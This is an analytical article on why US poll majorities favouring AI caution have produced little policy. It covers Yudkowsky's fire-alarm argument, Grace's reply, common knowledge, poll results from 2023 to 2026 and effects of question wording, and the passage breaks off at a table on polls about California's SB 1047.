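# Why majorities for AI caution in the polls have produced little policy

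## Why would a poll majority matter for action on AI risk?

Since 2023, pollsters have asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Most respondents have favoured caution: slower development, stricter rules, or safety tests before a company releases a new system. Yet governments have enacted few binding limits on the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

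In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law that sets safety requirements for frontier AI. Tam, in *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie in late November 2026, described several bipartisan bills, none of them yet law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December that states were acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

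A majority like that might be expected to matter in two ways. First, legislators want votes, so learning what voters want should influence them. The news site Vox suggested in its coverage of the poll that policymakers who knew their constituents' wishes might be emboldened to adopt more cautious policies. Second, people who privately worry about a danger may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and learning that most others worry too may free them to act. In the AI debate, this second idea goes back to an essay about fire alarms.

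### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In 2017, many researchers held that AGI was decades away and that work on making it safe could wait until some event showed it was near. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that year, in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no event would show this. He began by explaining what a fire alarm does for people in a building.

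Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people to leave a building mainly by creating common knowledge, rather than by telling them there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who would sit through the smoke get up for the alarm. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky's evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. By his account, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors feigning apathy responded 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it was thick enough to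 make them cough.

If each of the three students had acted independently, with the lone student's 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). In fact, someone responded in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. The sample is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Yudkowsky adds that he had read a number of replications with large effects, but allows that this result might yet fail to replicate, as others in psychology have.

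Psychologists explain the behaviour by pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people hold a view and most wrongly think that few others do. A teaching text from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, says it could arise in the smoky room because each person looks to the others for guidance, assumes that they know something, and fails to see that they are looking back for the same reason. Each student may suspect a fire and hide it to avoid looking panicky, or may take the others' calm as a sign that there is no fire and never become worried. Yudkowsky favours the first explanation, embarrassment. Katja Grace (2021), in a long reply to him for the research group AI Impacts, notes that Latane and Darley leaned towards the second. The difference matters for polls because a private survey of the room would find many worried people if the students were hiding their suspicions, but few if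 they had been reassured by each other's calm.

Yudkowsky then argues that AI will never set off anything like a fire alarm. Even the people closest to an invention misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Milestones do not resolve the uncertainty either, because the first impressive things machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers mostly learned that narrow techniques were enough to win at chess. A sceptic can give the same answer to any later milestone, so signs that powerful AI is near will appear but will always be open to dispute.

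He also suspects that confident talk of distant AGI came more from manners than from forecasting. At one conference, after a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He sees the same pattern in a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Asked when machines could fully automate all occupations, the researchers gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. A commenter on the essay suggests instead that the first group had just answered several questions about particular jobs and gave a later final date to stay consistent.

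The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay on its blog, and its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) passed on his conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or wait and, in the average case, not act until it is essentially over.

### Grace's reply

Grace tentatively accepts that people show less caution when others are watching, but she disputes that a fire alarm solves the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rings, and the participants who sit among actors still stay put. In a second film, people hear an alarm and wait, many of them growing more nervous, until someone in a vest tells them to go, and then they leave readily. Grace argues that if an alarm sometimes leaves people embarrassed to move, a person who hears one cannot be sure whether this is one of those times, so the alarm does not create common knowledge that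 leaving is acceptable.

She thinks that when alarms work, they do so in several humbler ways. They wake people who are asleep and give a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because whoever is in charge will be angry if they stay, and because the noise is horrible. Most of these effects come in degrees, so a little more evidence, or one more respectable person who admits to being worried, helps a little.

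She sees the same pattern in other dangers. Climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and Covid all prompted a good deal of precaution, and she knows of no single moment in any of them when worry became respectable. A few scientists grew concerned about certain recombinant DNA experiments, and although colleagues opposed these scientists to the end, the escalating argument led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. She describes the general pattern as a ratchet, in which embarrassment slows the growth of concern and action without stopping it.

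The evidence for this is fairly limited: two films, a month of Twitter posts, and a historical survey that Grace says rests partly on a quick look at Wikipedia. It is enough to show that societies sometimes act on a danger without an alarm, but not that they act soon enough, and Grace grants that the process doesn't look clearly adequate for AI. A commenter on her LessWrong essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that alarms may well be rare and that their rarity may be the problem, since a mechanism for creating common knowledge takes resources to establish and for most risks nobody has provided them.

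Grace comes close to this point when she remarks that people build fire alarms. She suggests that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like an alarm than the program AlphaGo's win at the board game Go was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement. A published poll is also a social signal that people create, and anyone with the money can commission one.

### From a smoky room to a legislature

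According to the argument about alarms, many people can see that advanced AI may be dangerous, but each holds back, unsure whether others see it too or would respect someone who acted on it. The argument also holds that no technical event will remove this doubt. If the doubt is what blocks action, then anything that removed it, such as a famous poll or a joint statement by respected figures, should unblock action.

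Yudkowsky does not take this last step. He was advising researchers who were deciding whether to start work on safety, and he told them to start. Extending the argument to voters and legislators requires a shaky extra assumption. A student can leave a smoky room alone, but a legislator who has stopped caring about looking foolish still needs a majority of colleagues to pass a law. Grace also points out that someone who writes a cautious rule for other people, at a distance and well before any emergency, shows little fear by doing so. Legislators are in roughly that position, which suggests that embarrassment should affect them less than it affects researchers.

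The public may never have been the group holding back, either. Vox recalled that in early 2023 a call to slow AI was "practically taboo" within the tech industry, which suggests that the embarrassment was among insiders. Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, took the July poll as a sign that elite and popular opinion were diverging.

Polls still seem to bear on the claim, because respondents answer individually, without seeing how others react. Pluralistic ignorance would produce a room in which 72% of people privately want to leave and nobody moves. But the figure could be the same if everyone knew that the others wanted to leave and the door was locked. A poll that only asks people what they want can't distinguish these two cases.

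### One voter and one legislator

Suppose that a voter took part in the 2023 poll, and that a legislator represents her district in Congress.

A voter who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe has awareness, meaning that she herself knows AI may be dangerous, whatever she thinks others know. Her policy preference is the answer she gives when asked whether she favours a measure, such as slowing down AI development. Awareness does not guarantee that preference. In the poll, 86% said that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 72% wanted to slow down, so at least 14% of respondents saw the danger but did not say they wanted to slow down.

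Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when she votes. Our voter may sincerely want AI slowed but still choose her candidate based on rents and hospital bills, without ever learning how the legislator voted on AI. She and a neighbour who would change parties over AI count equally toward the 72%. Only the neighbour could vote against the legislator because of AI, but he would need information beyond the poll to tell the two apart.

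A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe or want. The legislator may worry about AI but assume that his district is indifferent. The voter may also worry but assume that her neighbours find the topic silly. If most of the district is like her, it is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask people what they think everyone else would say, because a question about slowing AI only measures their own views.

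Now an aide shows the legislator the poll. His belief about the voters becomes more accurate, but he does not know whether the voter has learned that she is in the majority, whether his colleagues have seen the figure, or whether they know that he has. He would know all of this if the figure were common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody reasons through every step, but a public event, unlike an article that some people happen to read, creates common knowledge when all those present can see one another taking it in. This would happen if a moderator read out the figure at a debate between the legislator and his rival.

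The higher steps matter when one person's best move depends on what others will do. The legislator might sponsor a strict bill only if he expected colleagues to join him, and each colleague might be waiting for the same assurance. The content of the common knowledge also matters. Yudkowsky's alarm makes it common knowledge that people can react without shame. Even a very famous poll would make it common knowledge only that most people say they want AI slowed. A legislator could be certain of that and still expect a well-funded opponent to punish him for acting on it.

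Whether any of these gaps holds policy back depends on which obstacle is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose removal would change the outcome while the others remain. Suppose the legislator doesn't introduce a bill because he thinks his voters don't care. If he sees the poll, introduces the bill, and it passes, his mistaken belief was the binding constraint. But if a committee chair then refuses to schedule the bill, correcting the legislator's belief changed what he did without changing the law. Replacing only the chair would also have failed, because the legislator would not have introduced the bill. In that case neither obstacle was binding by itself, and a campaign that removed one of them would look like a failure even though it had done half of what the bill needed.

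## What do the polls find?

The July 2023 poll was the first that the AI Policy Institute commissioned, and it touched on most of what later pollsters have asked Americans about AI. Besides the 72% majority for slowing AI down, the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 82% of the voters YouGov surveyed did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Supporters of a federal agency to regulate it outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. About 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Overall, 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited.

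Broadcasters, universities and a think tank concerned with American competitiveness have since asked about the same subjects, and most of their results agree with the institute's. Their polls are a useful check because the institute exists to argue for caution, so its own poll could be misleading.

### How fast AI should go

In four polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% of Americans thought that AI was moving too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported 63% in February. YouGov, polling for The Economist, found 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) gives the later sample as 1,604 adult citizens. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in a late September poll by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with a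 research organisation at the University of Chicago. YouGov's six-point drop probably means little, since its two questions were similar but not identical and sampling error can shift a result by a few points.

Hardly anyone thinks AI is too slow. The share was 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls and 8% in AP-NORC's.

Someone can think AI is advancing too fast without wanting anybody to do anything about it. Other pollsters have asked what companies should do. Harris put that question to 2,123 adults in May 2025 (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to go quickly and accept mistakes. That December, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay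 ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the most useful version of the question because it gave people four options. It found that 30% want American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% want them to slow down. The total of 77% is the same as in the Harris poll, but the two groups disagree about whether to halt development, which matters to anyone drafting a law.

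Two polls from 2024 were less favourable to caution. Before asking for a preference, the polling firm Verasight gave respondents a reason to speed up AI development (better lives and richer economies) and a reason to slow it down (safety). Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up and 29% with neither. That May, the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2024) found that when respondents had to choose, 43% preferred to stay at the technological frontier and 35% preferred responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. This result is hard to reconcile with the eight in ten in the Fox poll, which also mentioned China. Either opinion changed greatly in nineteen months or the phrasing explains much of the difference.

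### What the government should do

In early 2026, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans thought their government was doing too little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 65% held this view, while 26% were content with the current amount of regulation and 8% thought there was too much. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough and 13% thought it was.

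Some people who expect AI to benefit the country also want more rules for it. In Annenberg's survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure and 43% of the small group who expected a very positive effect. People can look forward to what AI will do for medicine and still want somebody to inspect it. In the same survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, compared with 19% for the economy and 17% for mental health.

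People also say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. Gallup asked about this with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competitiveness, between 25 April and 5 May 2025 (dates from Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*). Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. Quinnipiac asked more bluntly in September whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no.

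Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants a crackdown on the AI industry, compiled many earlier polls in *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. They include a Pew study from April 2025 in which about six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The compilation leads with a figure from the same Gallup survey, that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. That number is less impressive than it looks, because it would include both people who want labels on AI-generated pictures and people who want a moratorium on new models.

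The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives more detail on what sort of regulation people want. In June 2026, the institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Another was a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and a third was no regulation, with all responsibility left to users. Voters chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over the ban by 66% to 21%. They chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%.

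In this poll, mandatory standards beat each alternative head to head, making them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Legislators therefore could not excuse inaction by saying that the majority opposes the status quo but is divided over what to replace it with. The poll was sponsored, its sample was fairly small, and the institute chose which alternatives to offer. But its ordering matches Quinnipiac's, where more people wanted to slow down than to stop.

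*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, found that majorities in both parties favoured five measures Congress was then considering, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

People agree less about who should do the regulating. When Fox News asked voters, 28% picked the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry was the most common single choice, but 61% chose one of the three public authorities. The AI Policy Institute's likely voters split almost identically when given only two choices, with 62% for standards led by government and 24% for standards led by companies. Most voters support public control but disagree about which authority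 should exercise it.

### Whether people trust the companies

The distrust that YouGov recorded in 2023 has lasted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% did not trust them much. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies themselves to develop and use AI responsibly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) found that 73% believed tech companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society.

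Pollsters also ask about trust in businesses that use AI, such as banks and employers, rather than the few companies that build frontier models. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly study with Bentley University, found that 27% of respondents trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

Pew's respondents had even less confidence in the US government than in the companies it would regulate. 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. So many Americans must want regulation from a government they expect to do it badly. This may weaken the demand in practice, because a voter who expects any law to fail has less reason to punish a legislator for not passing one.

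### What people think about superintelligence

Most of these questions are about AI in general, which for many respondents means the chatbot they use. Pew finds that almost half of American adults now use one. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, is much further from their experience. When YouGov asked in mid-2026 how AI's thinking and reasoning compared with humans', 43% said it was worse, 21% about the same and 17% better.

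In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked people about temporarily pausing work, until tougher rules exist, on AI that does better than people at most tasks. It attributed the idea to some experts. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure.

That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a similar result. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Yet half expected companies to build "expert-level" AI with minimal safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

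Far fewer people expect a catastrophe, and the share falls as the claim gets stronger. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% who saw a high risk to jobs. YouGov tested a statement adapted from Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed.

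Even if everyone who agreed with Yudkowsky's statement also favoured a pause, they would make up only about a third of the 67% who supported one in Verasight's poll. The polls were taken ten months apart, but the gap is too wide for the timing to explain. Most supporters of a pause seem to want one without believing that disaster is certain.

The main results, by subject:

| Subject | Who asked | When and whom | Question | Answers |
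|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023; 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up AI development | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% |
| | Harris with Axios | May 2025; 2,123 adults | Should companies go slowly and get AI right, or go quickly despite mistakes? | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
| | Fox News, from Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |
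| | Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, unsure 16% |
| | YouGov for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026; 1,604 adult citizens | Similar to Pew's | Too quickly 65%, right pace 22%, too slowly 1% |
| | AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Similar to Pew's | Too quickly 64%, right pace about 25%, too slowly 8% |
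| Regulation | Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, from Vigers and Lall | 25 April–5 May 2025; adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first | Keep rules 80%, speed 9% |
| | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, right amount 26%, too much 8% |
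| | Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough 74%, enough 13% |
| | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, none 8% |
| Trust | Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Little or none 59% |
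| | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Little or none 74%, some or a lot 24% |
| Superintelligence | Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | Favour 67%, oppose 16%, unsure 17% |
| | Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025; adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Support just under two-thirds |

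### Has caution grown since 2023?

The difference between the 72% from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 77% from 2026 is weak evidence of a rise, because the two questions offered different options. Questions that pollsters repeated in the same or nearly the same words are a better guide to how opinion has changed.

Gallup's study with Bentley University found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023. The share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's series starts in April 2025, so it misses the earlier concern that Gallup found in 2023. Given Gallup's figures, the rise in Quinnipiac's looks at least partly like a return to that earlier mood.

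When Quinnipiac asked again in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents had set off a public debate, the figure was 53%. The question is about daily life rather than catastrophe, so it may not measure that kind of alarm well. Still, the result doesn't suggest that frightening news moved opinion sharply. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) even found that opinion had warmed by early October, when 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

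Demand for regulation has risen more clearly. In a September 2024 YouGov poll cited by Public Citizen, 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar poll a year before. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share saying that the government does too little rose from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026, not much more than sampling error could produce. Worry has also grown. In the Fox poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

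The best available baseline for opinion on the pace of AI development is the 2023 AIMS survey. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. In 2026, Pew offered much the same four answers, and 63% chose "too quickly". The uncertain share was nearly the same in both surveys, but the share who thought the pace was fine was 11 points lower in Pew's. This would fit people who were content with the pace becoming uneasy, although two pollsters with different samples can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to opinion.

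Caution was already the most common view in 2023, and it has probably gained ground since, more on regulation and pace than on whether AI is harmful overall. It has not faded as people have become more familiar with AI. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew's questions differed slightly between the two years. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

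### Differences by country, age and party

These results are all American and do not represent world opinion. Gallup's research page, *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a study of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. A government seeking an international agreement to slow AI would therefore have to negotiate with some countries whose citizens are keener on the technology than its own.

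In the United States, polls differ on which generation is most cautious about AI. In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age. But in the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and Gallup has found that opinions of AI have worsened most among young adults.

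Party is the division that matters most for legislation, and in 2023 it hardly existed. Republicans were slightly likelier than Democrats to think AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Later polls vary a good deal. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that members of the two parties saw almost equal risk in AI, while other surveys that year showed wide gaps:

| When | Source | View | Democrats | Republicans |
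|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup, from Public Citizen | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
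| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is small when people judge whether AI is risky or should stay under control, and larger when they judge the government's record, which for many Republicans means judging their own president. On the two questions about pace, which are similar enough to compare, the gap grew from 5 points in early summer to 22 in late September. If that change is real and not a difference between pollsters, more of it came from Republicans becoming less worried (12 points) than from Democrats becoming more worried (5 points).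 President Trump publicly opposed slowing AI down, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* in the Los Angeles Times. Some Republicans may have followed him, but none of these polls tested that.

Pew has the strongest evidence that the parties are diverging, because it asked the same questions twice. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The change of party in the White House between the polls probably explains much of this reversal, but it less easily explains the new gap over companies.

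AI remains less partisan than most issues. Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas, and the parties were closer on AI regulation than on any other. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have handled it better. On the policies themselves, thin majorities of Republicans still sided with caution, with 54% doing so in the September poll on pace and 53% in Annenberg's poll on regulation.

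## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Three polls in 2023 found that 33%, 49% and 72% of Americans wanted slower AI development or thought it was moving too fast. The polls were only months apart, and much of the difference comes from the answer choices each pollster offered.

Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, describe the poll with the lowest figure, which the research firm Public First ran in March with 2,052 adults. The results on pace are in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the group kept updating until January 2024. People could choose to accelerate AI development, slow it down or continue at around the same pace, and the same pace was the most popular answer. The AIMS survey, from the Sentience Institute, also had a middle answer, that the pace was fine. YouGov's July poll for the AI Policy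 Institute offered only two directions. It also came at the subject in several ways, so the same 1,001 voters produced quite different majorities:

| Poll in 2023 | Question | Slower | No change | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Slow down, continue at the same pace or accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS survey | Is the pace too fast, fine or too slow? | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Slow down, or develop and deploy more quickly | 72% | Not offered | 12% |
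| Same poll | Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up (after brief arguments) | 82% | Not offered | 8% |
| Same poll | Would it be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly? | 62% agree | Not offered | 26% disagree |

The first two polls offer an obvious answer to people who are content with today's pace, but the third does not. If Public First had dropped its middle option, and the 39% who chose it had split three to one for slowing down, as those who chose a direction did, the result would have been about 62% to 21%. The same calculation for the AIMS survey gives about 78% to 4%. Nobody knows how the contented people would have split, and some would have said they were unsure. But removing one option could nearly double the share for slowing down without anyone changing their mind.

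The institute's widely quoted figure of 72% to 8% seems to combine the results of two of these questions. AI Impacts lists 72% to 12% for the plain choice and 82% to 8% for the version with arguments, and the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported the poll as 82% to 8%. The fairer figure for the plain choice is therefore 72% to 12%, which is still six to one.

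Two-way questions also hide how firmly people lean, because they count strong and weak leanings equally. When Verasight used a seven-point scale in January 2024, 47% of respondents were on the side of slowing down. This included the 24% of all respondents who chose the end of the scale and the 14% who chose the point next to the middle.

### Why people agree with pollsters

Some people agree with any statement a pollster gives them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of the use of surveys in AI research, attributes it to a wish to be agreeable, a lack of motivation, or a guess at what the researchers hope to hear. In 2023, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that 91% of Americans agreed that AI "requires careful management". Few people seem likely to disagree with that statement, since even an executive racing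 to build the most powerful model could accept it.

The AIMS survey gives a rough measure of the bias toward agreeing. In it, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, and 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. The figures total 108%, so at least 8% of people seem ready to agree with both positions.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to remain free to regulate AI. They showed voters five statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Voters agreed by 60% with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. But 35% also agreed with David Sacks, then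 the White House's AI adviser, that the country should clear away red tape for its AI companies, and only 21% disagreed. All five statements drew more agreement than disagreement, though the margin was only one point for Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. A pollster who had tested only Sacks' statement could have reported that voters favour deregulation.

Sponsors can affect what the public learns from polls even when they ask fair questions, because they decide which results to release. AI Impacts gives this warning about polls by Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, which may have agendas. The AI Policy Institute said at its launch that its core mission was to show that the public has valid concerns about AI, so a poll showing little public concern would have been awkward for it. Commercial interests can also favour caution. *AI guardrails more popular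 than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, many of whose jobs are threatened by AI.

A question can also give reasons for only one answer. In early April 2023, YouGov showed people a message in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, then asked whether they supported one. 69% did and 13% were opposed. In a follow-up that month, support was 58% and opposition 23%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then tried a more neutral version. One YouGov version had mentioned more than a thousand technology leaders calling for a pause, but Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and added that others disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%.

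The counterargument may not explain that last drop. One of YouGov's versions included a short statement of opposition, and 60% were still in favour. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and drew its sample from a different source.

How a poll treats undecided people can change its result as much as the arguments do. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. Six months earlier, a Monmouth University telephone poll had found almost the same support, 55%, but 41% opposition and hardly anyone undecided. So the institute could report support of four to one, while Monmouth found a modest majority. Monmouth had compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines,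 and this may have put some people off. But Rethink Priorities used nearly the same comparison and found 70% in favour and 21% against, so differences between samples must matter too.

Some respondents may have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many people answer questions about unfamiliar issues more or less at random. He had studied interviews with the same Americans over four years, and on some issues their later answers had little to do with their earlier ones. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

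Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction also differ between polls. Public First asked about the next hundred years, offered six possible answers, and got a median of 1%. Rethink Priorities asked about the period to 2100 and got a median of 15%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be far below 15%, because the same public ranks several other dangers above AI.

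Random answers cannot produce a lopsided majority, because people who guess between two options split about evenly and pull the result towards a tie. When the AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, at most 16% of the sample could have been guessing. The greater danger is that the question's wording sways people who have no settled view. Rival pollsters in California showed in 2024 how large this effect can be.

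### Polls about one California bill

Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of very large AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. As the legislature neared its final votes in August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which more voters opposed the bill than supported it. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, printed the questions, which the polling firm Bold Decision had put to 1,005 likely voters. The AI Policy Institute was polling Californians about the same bill that summer:

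| Poll in 2024 | How the question described the bill | Arguments included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
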